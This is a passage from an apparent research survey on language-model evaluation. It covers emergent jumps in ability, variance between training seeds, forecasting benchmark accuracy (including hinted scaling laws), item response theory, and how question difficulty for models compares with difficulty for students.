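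*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, instead of by size. Models with the same loss performed equally well on a range of tasks, even if they differed in size and amount of training, as long as they had the same architecture and their training text came from the same source and was split into tokens in the same way. On some tasks, performance rose above chance only once the loss had fallen below a threshold, even when performance was scored with continuous measures.

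*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines one such jump in more detail. It uses very small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, trained from ten random starting points at each size. In one task, the model sees the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of the training and then jumped between two consecutive saved copies of the model. A scoring rule or distractors can't explain this jump, because the measurement used neither.

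The jump came when several attention heads learned which parts of the earlier text to attend to. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the improvement by imposing the attention patterns from the copy just after the jump on the copy just before it. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, whereas some runs of smaller models never did. These results are evidence that sudden learning happens, but because each task consisted of a single prompt, they are much weaker evidence about how often it causes a jump on a test such as MMLU, which mixes thousands of different questions.

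### Eighty runs of one model

A jump can also come from comparing single training runs. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so models of the same size can score differently. Suppose a run scores 70% if it learns a skill and 25% if it doesn't, and the probability of learning the skill is 10%, 50% and 90% at three model sizes. The average over many runs rises in equal steps, from 29.5% to 47.5% to 65.5%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size will probably see 25% from the smallest and 70% from the largest, with a sudden rise somewhere between.

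Zhao, Qin and colleagues found this kind of split on MMLU in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026). To avoid 80 full training runs, they took the finished base models Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

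When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training text, the accuracy of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two clusters across runs. Some runs scored near 0% because the model failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the others scored at or above chance (25%). With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near 0%, and with more than 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better with 10% MMLU questions.

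The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the continuous loss on MMLU instead of accuracy, so right-or-wrong marking alone does not explain them. A statistical test on the loss rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The loss on ordinary training text formed one smooth cluster, so the runs that failed on MMLU were not simply bad runs.

The effect of size is less certain. The larger model went through its training text five times and the smaller one twice, so the larger model had more training as well as more parameters. It also split into clusters when the text contained fewer MMLU questions. Much of the gap between the clusters comes from answer format. A model that learns to answer with a letter but knows nothing about the subject rises from 0% to 25% by guessing.

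In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds per size. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The only real threshold was that models with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. A task can therefore require a minimum size that is well below the size at which most runs succeed.

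Companies usually train only one full model of each size, so we can't tell from a published score at chance whether another training run of the same model would also have scored at chance.

### How well accuracy curves extrapolate

Developers want to predict a large model's score before they pay to train it. Some fit accuracy directly against training compute, as Krajewski and colleagues did. Others first predict the loss and then convert it into accuracy. The results are mixed, especially for models whose accuracy is close to chance.

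*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check whether performance followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. It did so closely on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance fell as models improved, rose and fell, was very noisy, had no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

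A task that follows a clean S-shaped curve counts as irregular here, because the steepness of the rise cannot be predicted from the flat start. The 39% is therefore not the share of tasks on which larger models do better, and it is not the share of forecasts that come true either. The results for all 46 tasks come from one set of models, and the pattern can change with the set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in this study but followed a clean curve in a second study that used more answer options and different models. BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, showed no visible trend in the second study, probably because the models tested were too similar in loss.

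This is compatible with the more optimistic results from Krajewski and colleagues, who left out models with accuracy close to chance. Forecasting accuracy from models that already score above chance is easier than predicting when a model will begin to do so.

Poor training settings may explain some failures too. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They could recover a reliable curve for the loss when they tried 256 combinations of settings per size, but not when they tried 4 or 16. Larger models were much less sensitive to their settings. A researcher who tunes the small models too little will therefore underestimate them and draw the wrong curve. Even with better tuning, the researcher still has to predict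 accuracy from the loss.

More flexible forecasting methods do better than a fixed curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict how accuracy would develop during the rest of a training run. It received the accuracies from the first 20% of the run and the probabilities that the model gave to individual tokens of ordinary text. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the logistic curves received the true future loss. The table gives some of the errors in percentage points, next to those from always predicting the average accuracy in the forecaster's training data:

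| Test | Average accuracy | Logistic curve | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

On MMLU, the logistic curve was hardly better than no curve. An error of 3.6 points is larger than the margin by which many weak models beat chance. Forecasting was also easier for the neural network than it would be for a developer planning a larger model, because the network was given the beginning of every run it forecast.

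There is less evidence on hard questions. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), earlier forecasting methods had not been tried on reasoning tests such as those in graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

### Hints that lift weak models off the floor

If every small model scores near zero, many different curves fit the data equally well. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from AIME, a mathematics contest. A standard curve fitted to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100%, but it scored 12%.

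Their solution is to make the test easier by a controlled amount until the small models start to succeed. The basic version works as follows:

1. The researchers obtain a worked solution to every problem and reword it so that it does not contain the final answer.
2. They show each small model the first part of the solution and ask it to finish the problem. They repeat this at eleven hint levels, from nothing (0) to the whole solution (1).
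3. They fit one formula to all the scores, with both training compute (or model size) and hint level as inputs.
4. They set the hint level to 0, enter the compute of the large model, and read off the forecast for the original test.

The formula is

$$\text{accuracy}=\max\bigl(F,\;L+(A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)\bigr)$$

where $C$ is the base-10 logarithm of compute or model size, $H$ is the hint level and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. $F$ and $L$ determine the floor, $A$ is the ceiling, and the three $\beta$s are constants. Above the floor, a larger hint has the same effect as a larger model, and $\beta_2/\beta_1$ is the exchange rate between them.

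Suppose $\beta_1$ is 2 and $\beta_2$ is 4, the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 100%. Showing half the solution is then worth ten times as much compute. With a suitable $\beta_3$, the scores are:

| Training compute | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 10 units | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 units | 50.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% |

The first two models' scores without hints could easily be noise, so they are little help in predicting the third model's score. But with hints, their scores cover the range from 0.2% to 50%, which is enough to estimate how accuracy depends on compute and to forecast 50% for the third model.

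van Adrichem and colleagues also tried two other kinds of hint. *Masking* shows the whole solution with a random part of its words hidden. *Logit mixing* adds the preferences of a stronger model, the teacher, to those of the weak model each time it chooses a token, and the hint level determines how much weight the teacher has.

The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult expert questions). The median error in forecasting the largest model's score fell from 21 percentage points with a standard curve to 4.3 with hints. For the two Qwen2.5 models on AIME, it fell from 88 points to 3. The longest extrapolation used Delphi, a series of base models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. Logit mixing predicted the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.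 The standard curve's prediction was 13 points too low.

This works only if a weak model can use the hint, and most of the Delphi models got little from partial solutions. Those with less than a tenth of the largest model's compute scored at most 12% even when they saw the whole solution up to the answer. For longer extrapolations on Delphi, forecasts from masking were too low and those from partial solutions were too high, so their average was accurate partly because the errors cancelled. Averaging over extra training runs with different seeds reduced the mean error of logit mixing from 10.2 points to 3.3, as one would expect if single runs vary as much as those of Zhao and colleagues.

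### Adapting hints to a floor of 25%

These experiments used free-response tests, where guesses are almost never right. For a four-option test, the formula would need a floor at the chance score of 25%, or at the measured score of very small models. This is a simple change because $F$ and $L$ are already adjustable.

Noise is harder to deal with. On AIME problems, two correct answers out of 100 are strong evidence that a model is not guessing. On four-option items, it takes 33 correct answers out of 100. An evaluator would therefore need many more four-option items to detect a small hint's effect on a weak model. On free-response tests, evaluators often get a signal from weak models by giving them many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if at least one succeeds. This method is useless on multiple-choice tests, because a guesser with ten independent attempts at a four-option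 item gets it right at least once 94% of the time.

The hint can also change the floor. If half a solution rules out two of the three distractors, a model that understands only that much will score 50% by guessing between the remaining options. Even a model that cannot follow the argument may pick the option whose wording is most like the hint. Part of the gain would then come from elimination or word matching, which the model could not use on the original test. One way to control for this would be to show the model the hint and the options without the question, and use that score as the floor for each hint level.

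A model that cannot connect an answer with its letter may stay at 25% no matter how much of the solution it sees, so the completion format would be safer for weak models. Mixing in a teacher's logits is especially problematic in the letter format, because the whole answer is one token and the teacher would supply it. Even a faint signal from the teacher would decide the answer of a model with no preference among the letters, but it would not overturn a better model's confident wrong answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues noticed a related problem on free-response tests, where a very weak model can outscore a stronger one if the teacher has enough influence.

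Finally, the formula assumes that accuracy never falls as models grow. On a four-option test, accuracy can fall below the 25% expected from guessing when models learn to prefer a plausible wrong answer. Overall accuracy can also stay flat because losses on hard questions cancel gains on easy ones. An evaluator would have to check for both before trusting a forecast that starts from chance accuracy.

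## How the difficulty of a question is measured

An evaluator must decide which questions are hard before checking whether losses on them offset gains on easy ones. Researchers use five main measures of difficulty: the question's school grade, an expert's rating, the share of people who answer it correctly, the number of steps in its solution, and the answers many language models give to it. The first four are meant to measure difficulty for people. The measures often give different results, so the claim that models fail on hard questions can be true under one measure and false under another.

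### School grade

The examiners who wrote each ARC question assigned it a grade level. The table shows what percentage of each set comes from each grade.

| Grade | Challenge Set | Easy Set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 19.5 | 21.2 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 14.4 | 10.7 |
| 8 | 41.4 | 41.2 |
| 9 | 8.8 | 8.7 |

The average grade level of the questions is 6.75 in the Challenge Set and 6.65 in the Easy Set. A question's grade level is therefore almost no help in predicting whether both of the text-matching programs used to define the sets got it wrong. It may be a better predictor of difficulty for children, but Clark and colleagues report that difficulty overlaps heavily between grades, because each grade contains a mixture of easy and difficult questions. An exam for eighth-graders needs some questions that nearly all of them can answer and some that only the best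 can, so a question's grade level mostly shows when schools teach the material.

Grade is also too coarse to rank many questions. About 41% of ARC's questions are from grade 8, and grade cannot separate them by difficulty. MMLU-Pro has only two levels, high school and college, and many of its questions have neither label.

### Expert ratings, solution steps and the share of people correct

Experts can rate the difficulty of each question separately, which gives a finer measure, but their ratings can be poor. Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, gave three professors 112 true/false questions from two university courses on machine learning. The professors knew the subject but had not taught these courses. They saw the correct answers and estimated what percentage of students had got each question right.

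The rank correlation between the professors' estimates and the actual percentages of correct answers was between −0.01 and 0.24, depending on the professor and the course. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed.) Averaging the three estimates did not help. The professors agreed moderately well with one another about which questions ought to be hard, but the students' results did not follow their expectations. Difficulty may be unusually hard to estimate for true/false questions, since guessing alone brings the share of correct answers to 50% and leaves less variation to predict.

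*Item facility*, the share of people who answer a question correctly, is observed rather than judged, but it depends on who took the test. In the US national school assessment, only fourth-graders answer the fourth-grade questions, so a question that 60% of them get right is easier than one that 60% of twelfth-graders get right.

Guessing inflates the share of students who answer a question correctly, as it does a model's score. Some students also click through a test without reading it. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* notes that this biases the estimates most on easy tests. If a tenth of the students pick at random on a four-option question that everyone else gets right, the share correct falls from 100% to 92.5%. If the question is so hard that attentive students also score 25%, the random picks don't change the share correct.

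Exam boards usually keep their questions and students' answers confidential, so many studies use measures of difficulty that are easier to obtain, such as the number of steps in a written solution. This makes sense for calculations, where every step is another chance to make a mistake. It works less well for questions that mainly test recall, because naming a common mineral and naming an obscure enzyme both take one step, even though the enzyme is harder to recall.

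### Item response theory

The remaining measure uses language models' answers. The simplest version is the share of models that get a question right, but like the share of people, it depends on which ones were tested. *Item response theory* accounts for this by estimating every test-taker's ability and every question's difficulty at the same time. Educational testers developed it for people, and researchers now apply it to models by treating each one as a test-taker.

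The simplest formula is the one-parameter or *Rasch* model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. It is 50% if they are equal, 73% if ability is one point higher, and 88% if ability is two points higher. Adding one point to every ability and every difficulty would not change these probabilities, so researchers choose the zero point by convention.

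The abilities and difficulties are unknown at the start, so a computer program tries values for all of them. It calculates how probable those values make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers, and adjusts them until that probability stops increasing.

Suppose strong models with an ability of 2 got question A right 70% of the time, and weak models with an ability of 0 did equally well on question B. The questions are equally hard if difficulty is measured by the share of correct answers. In the Rasch model, a 70% success rate means that ability exceeds difficulty by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Question A therefore has a difficulty of 1.15 and question B a difficulty of −0.85.

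If every language model answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in essentially the same order as the share of language models that answered each one correctly.

The formula has strict assumptions. *The test of basic Mechanics Conceptual Understanding (bMCU)*, which describes a physics test for schools, lists them: all the questions must measure the same ability, they must do so in every subgroup of test-takers, and they must all separate strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. The Rasch model also assumes that the probability of a correct answer falls toward zero as ability falls. Ormerod and Kim (2026), in *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, point out that this leaves no room for guessing, and that the three-parameter model corrects it:

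$$P(\text{correct})=c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The *guessing parameter* $c$ is the probability that a very weak test-taker gets the question right. On a four-option question it should be about 0.25, although it can be lower if weak test-takers are drawn to a particular wrong answer. With a guessing parameter, a test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty scores halfway between $c$ and 100%, rather than 50%. The *discrimination* $a$ determines how steeply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability near the question's difficulty.

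### What happens when the formula leaves out guessing

The table compares the Rasch and three-parameter formulas for a four-option question, with $a=1$ and $c=0.25$. The last column gives the difference between ability and difficulty that would produce the three-parameter score under the Rasch formula.

| Ability minus difficulty | Rasch probability | Three-parameter probability | Difference inferred by Rasch |
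|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 26% | −1.0 |
| −2 | 12% | 34% | −0.7 |
| 0 | 50% | 62.5% | +0.5 |
| +2 | 88% | 91% | +2.3 |

For a model two points below the question's difficulty, the Rasch formula gives 12%, less than half the score expected from random guessing. If such a model really scores 34%, the formula can fit that score only if the question is rated as easier, or the model as more able, than it is. The questions in the first two rows differ in difficulty by two points, but their estimated difficulties differ by only about 0.4 points. The formula therefore understates the differences between the hardest questions, where an evaluator would want to know whether a model's ability is slightly or far too low.

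In practice, the models in a study differ in ability, so the size of the distortion varies. If all the questions have the same number of options, their order of difficulty usually stays the same, because a harder question still gets fewer correct answers. The order can change if the number of options varies. For example, a model whose ability is two points below the difficulty of a two-option question gets it right 56% of the time. If the same model's ability equals the difficulty of a ten-option question, it gets that question right 55% of the time. The Rasch formula would give the two questions almost the same difficulty, although the two-option question is two points harder.

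BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of logic and language tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), its tasks have between 2 and 19 answer options on the public leaderboard that many researchers take their data from.

Adding a guessing parameter often improves the fit. *Faster ≠ Smarter*, a study of children's response times, found that the Rasch model fitted the test poorly on its own but acceptably once each question had a fixed guessing parameter. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted formulas with one, two and three parameters to the answers of about 100 language models. The formulas with more parameters fitted better in most cases.

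They also used each formula to pick the most informative half of the questions. On a free-response mathematics test, the formulas with and without guessing picked almost the same questions. The selections overlapped less on a translated version of MMLU, as one would expect if guessing matters mainly on multiple-choice tests.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), however, found that a guessing parameter improved the fit on only one of eight safety tests, and only by the more lenient of two criteria. The study counted safe responses as correct answers. Safe responses are not usually chosen from a short list, so there may have been little guessing to model. For all eight tests, the study also rejected the assumption that every question in a test has equal discrimination.

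The guessing parameter is hard to estimate because only the answers of very weak test-takers provide evidence about it. If 30% of models get a question right, the question may be very hard and the models may be guessing, or it may be fairly hard and some of them may know the answer. *Modeling person guessing as a random effect* reports large errors in a simulation with 500 test-takers and six questions, where the three-parameter model's difficulty estimates were typically off by 1.4 points. However, the simulation was a hard test for the three-parameter model, because the simulated test-takers differed in how much they guessed, while the model's guessing parameter varies only by question.

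*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* compromises by setting the guessing parameter $c$ from the number of options and estimating only the other parameters. This keeps the Rasch model's simplicity and avoids predicting scores below chance, but it would still be wrong for questions on which weak models score below chance.

### Difficulty from the answers of thousands of models

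The largest comparison of human and model difficulty comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, 2025). They downloaded existing results for six tests from Hugging Face's public leaderboard and fitted a separate Rasch model to each test. The number of language models ranged from 4,354 for BIG-Bench Hard to 5,870 for GSM8K (school mathematics). The ARC data covered 5,611 language models and 1,170 questions, all from the Challenge Set. The other tests were MMLU-Pro, MATH (competition problems) and MuSR (questions about long stories such as murder mysteries).

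Across all the tests, most correlations between model difficulty and human measures of difficulty were between −0.3 and 0.3. ARC had the most human measures: school grade, a three-level expert rating, and two scales for the kind of thinking a question requires. All of them had only weak positive correlations with model difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, most human measures had no correlation or a negative one. The table shows some of the highest and lowest correlations.

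| Test | Human measure | Rank correlation with model difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Length of the answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Number of solution steps | 0.49 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Length of the question | 0.42 |
| MATH | Number of solution steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR | Length of the answer | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro | Length of the answer | −0.28 |

The number of steps predicts difficulty on GSM8K but not on MATH. One possible reason is that the leaderboard uses only MATH problems from the hardest of five levels. A measure that separates easy problems from hard ones may not rank problems correctly when they are all hard. The same applies to ARC, because the study included no questions from the Easy Set.

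A question's grade level can differ widely from its difficulty for models. A third-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was among the hardest tenth of questions for models, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about a harmful effect of building a dam was among the easiest tenth. The leaderboard tests ARC in the completion format, so some questions may be hard for models only because the models see the options one at a time.

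Leaving out guessing probably does not explain the weak correlations on ARC. Nearly all ARC questions have four options, so the Rasch model, which ignores guessing, should still rank their difficulty in roughly the right order. Kordi and colleagues tried formulas that included guessing but dropped them because the estimates became unstable. For example, some easy questions were rated as very hard but easy to guess. When the formula also included a parameter that limits how well even the best models can do, questions that no model had answered correctly were placed in the middle of the difficulty scale.

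Kordi and colleagues tested their difficulty estimates on two newer models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 30B-A3B, whose answers had not been used to make the estimates. This avoided the circularity of showing that models do worse on questions that models get wrong. When each test was divided into ten equal groups by difficulty, the two models' accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest. Model difficulty therefore predicts which questions a new model will fail, which the human measures mostly predict poorly.

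*GIM* (2026) checks difficulty estimates from item response theory against the number of tokens models use. On a test whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, token use rose steadily with estimated difficulty, and models from essentially every family used more tokens on the harder tasks.

Kordi and colleagues also got almost the same difficulty ranking from a random quarter of their models as from the full set, with correlations of at least 0.998. But every sample came from the same leaderboard, so this does not show that a very different set of models would produce a similar ranking.

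A question's difficulty for a model also depends partly on the language it is written in. Dhar and colleagues estimated difficulty separately for translations of the same mathematics problems into 11 languages. The average rank correlation between the difficulty estimates for two languages was about 0.5, with 0.72 for German and Russian and 0.19 for French and Telugu.

### Where models and people disagree

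Grades and step counts only approximate how hard a question is for people, so a weak correlation with them might just mean that they are poor approximations. Li, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) by using exams with difficulty data from real students. They gave the questions to 21 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, and fitted a Rasch model to the answers.

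| Exam | Rank correlation of student and model difficulty | Questions that over 90% of models solve | The same, among the hardest third for students |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

The correlations are positive but weak. Many questions that students find hard are easy for nearly all the models, especially in medicine, where a model can draw on far more text than a student can remember. The reverse is rare, as at most 1.3% of the questions that students found easiest were too hard for most of the models.

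The figure for medicine is low partly because the exam was too easy for the language models. With 21 models, "over 90%" means that 19, 20 or 21 of them answered a question correctly, so three-quarters of the medical questions shared only three scores. That is too few for the Rasch model to rank those questions properly by how hard the language models found them. On the other three exams, nearly all the language models solved a much smaller share of the questions that were hard for students than of all the questions, so difficulty for students and difficulty for models do overlap.

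In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) compared the probability a model gave to the correct option with the share of students who chose it. For 18 models, the correlations on the easiest level of Cambridge reading questions ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. They were lower or inconsistent elsewhere, and larger models did not agree with students more than smaller ones did.

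In some groups of fourth-grade history questions, several models were more confident about the questions that students found harder. Each group had only 15 to 37 questions, and the models were very similar, so one unusual group could produce the same odd result in several of them.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) uses simple questions that current models sometimes fail, such as counting objects in a picture or following a chain of logic. Four people answered each of 315 questions, and 18 models answered the 136 that remained after quality checks. Across 19 types of task, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, so the tasks people found harder tended to be easier for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the tasks models did worst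 on, although people found them easy.

The way the questions were chosen may account for part of this. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several strong models failed it at least once. A logic question that such a model fails is probably tricky enough to fool people too, whereas the model may miscount overlapping objects even in an ordinary picture. This would make people look worse on the tasks that models do well. The human and model scores also come from different sets of questions, and more than half of the questions in the final test include images. The result is therefore weak evidence about text-only multiple-choice tests.

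In the final set, how hard a question was for people did not predict how hard it was for the models. The models correctly answered 89% of the questions that all four people had solved and 93% of those that only three had solved.

Text-only tasks can also produce reversals. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), over 80% of people found the words "loll" and "illicit", but models missed both 98% of the time. Models may have trouble with doubled consonants because they process text as tokens rather than letters.

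### Where they agree

Agreement between people and models about difficulty is easier to find when all the questions are of one kind. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested both on garden-path sentences, which at first lead readers toward a wrong interpretation. The order of difficulty across sentence types was similar for people and models, and the similarity was greater for larger models.

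*The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch puzzles, in which the solver must find a word that links several clues, by how many of three human answers were correct. Aya Expanse 32B's accuracy rose with each group, from 17.8% on puzzles that all three people got wrong to 46.8% on those that all three got right. The pattern was less clear for smaller models, perhaps because they solved so few puzzles; Mistral 7B's accuracy never exceeded 8.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people got wrong, so questions that are hard for people and weaker models can be easy for a strong model.

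*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared how long people spent on a question with how many tokens models used on it. Models used more tokens on the questions that took people longer, even after the researchers controlled for question length, since longer questions take more time to read.

Researchers can also combine or adjust models' mistakes to help predict how hard people will find a question. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had language models play students of different abilities and fitted an item response model to their answers to real school mathematics questions. The resulting difficulty estimates ranked a question that students found hard above one that they found easy 77% to 90% of the time. Models that were weaker at mathematics often simulated students better, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that strong models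 solve too many questions to show which ones are hard.

Zotos and colleagues also trained a small program to predict students' results from how uncertain nine language models were about each true/false question. Its best rank correlations were 0.85 for one course and 0.58 for the other, compared with 0.24 for the professors. But each of the program's figures is based on only about a dozen test questions, and the program had learned from real students' results on the rest of the exam. *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2024) used a larger set of 451 psychology questions and, without such training, found only weak correlations between models' uncertainty and students' answers.

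Human measures of difficulty also differ from one another, so a single correlation cannot establish how similar people and models are. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) cites work by Hase and colleagues, who found that several reasonable definitions of difficulty had little correlation with each other, but that each helped predict how well language models did. A measure can therefore rank individual questions poorly and still show that average accuracy is lower on a large group of hard questions than on a large group of easy ones.

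## How accuracy falls with difficulty and school grade

Language models usually get fewer questions right as the questions get harder or come from higher grades, but the size of the drop varies widely. One model from 2023 scored 3 to 11 points lower on eighth-grade science questions than on questions from lower grades. In a 2026 study, small models scored 49 points lower on the hardest level of a mathematics test than on the easiest. On Polish mathematics exams, the best model did equally well on those for students aged about 15 and those for students aged about 19. Much of this variation comes from how strong the model is relative to the difficulty of the questions, and from which subjects each level covers.

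### Llama 2 70B from third grade to college

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested Llama 2 70B, a base model from 2023, on questions from several levels. They pooled ARC's Easy and Challenge Sets and left out grade 9. They also used StrategyQA, yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K, the free-response school mathematics problems. The prompts contained up to ten worked examples. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last column is calculated from the model's overall accuracy and the number of hard items.

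| Test | Items | Chance score | Which items count as hard | Hard items | All other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, grades 3 to 8 | 3,521 | 25 | grade 8 | 86–90 | 93–97 |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | 50 | 4 or 5 facts to combine | 66–68 | 74 |
| GSM8K | 2,065 | about 0 | 6 to 11 solution steps | 24–28 | 62 |

The range for ARC is wide because it covers three ways of choosing the hard items: by grade, by expert rating and by the kind of thinking required. After correction for guessing, accuracy on ARC falls from 91–96% in the lower grades to 81–87% in grade 8. On StrategyQA it falls from 48% to about 34%. Accuracy falls much more steeply on GSM8K, which needs no correction for guessing.

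Hase and colleagues also used 1,143 high-school and 603 college items from MMLU, in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science. Accuracy was lower on the college items. Accuracy on the two levels combined was 56.8%, compared with 91.8% on ARC, or 42% and 89% after correction for guessing. Accuracy therefore fell far more between ARC's school science and this material for older students than it did within ARC. Some of that drop probably comes from the difference in subjects, because ARC has no mathematics or computer science exams.

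Accuracy fell as difficulty increased by almost every measure that Hase and colleagues tried, including question length and the question's difficulty for smaller models. The only exception was answer length on MMLU.

This is compatible with the weak agreement Kordi and colleagues found between school grade and difficulty for models. If a model answers 95% of lower-grade items and 88% of eighth-grade items correctly, the correlation between an item being eighth-grade and the model getting it wrong is only about 0.13.

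The difficulty of the examples in the prompt doesn't seem to explain the drop in accuracy either. On ARC and MMLU, Llama 2 70B did about as well on hard items after seeing easy worked examples as after seeing hard ones. The 7B and 13B versions did too on the college items.

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) reports a similar fall in accuracy for six models on six datasets, including ARC, when it splits the items into easy, medium and hard thirds. Its difficulty ratings for ARC come from an item response model fitted to language models' answers, so the fall on ARC is partly a result of how difficulty was measured.

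### Fourth, eighth and twelfth grade in the United States

*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested 11 models on 489 multiple-choice items from the US national school assessment, 249 in mathematics and 240 in reading. It used only items without pictures or tables. The table shows accuracy in percent for the average model and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

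| Subject and model | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of 11 models | 85.5 | 78.0 | 68.8 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 87.8 | 77.4 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B | 93.9 | 91.5 | 80.0 |
| Reading, average of 11 models | 90.2 | 86.1 | 77.3 |
| Reading, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0 | 93.1 | 85.1 |
| Reading, Llama 3.1 70B | 98.0 | 93.1 | 83.6 |

All 11 models scored lower on grade 12 questions than on grade 4 questions, in both subjects. If every item had four options, the average mathematics score after correction for guessing would fall from 81% in grade 4 to 71% and then to 58% in grade 12. Tests for older students sometimes offer more options, and if the grade 12 items had five, the corrected grade 12 average would be 61%. The expected score from pure guessing would also fall from 25% to 20%, even if the questions were no harder.

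In mathematics, the larger Llama model's lead grew from 6 points in grade 4 to 14 in grade 8 and 17 in grade 12. In reading, the two models were never more than 2 points apart. The grade-12 mathematics set has only 61 items, so the 17-point lead is about ten questions, and its exact size is uncertain.

Srivatsa and colleagues also used a Rasch model to place the language models on the students' ability scale. They estimated each item's difficulty from the share of students who answered it correctly, then expressed each language model's ability as a percentile among students in the grade tested, where 50 is the average student. Random guessing lands between the 1st and the 7th percentile, depending on the subject and grade.

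Measured by percentile among students, the fall in mathematics is much smaller. Llama 3.1 70B was at the 99.6th percentile in grade 4 and the 96th in grade 12, although its accuracy fell by 14 points. Twelfth-grade items are harder for twelfth-graders too, so a model can get fewer of them right and still rank near the top. In reading, some models' percentiles fell along with their accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from the 99.7th percentile to the 68th as its accuracy went from 96% to 76%.

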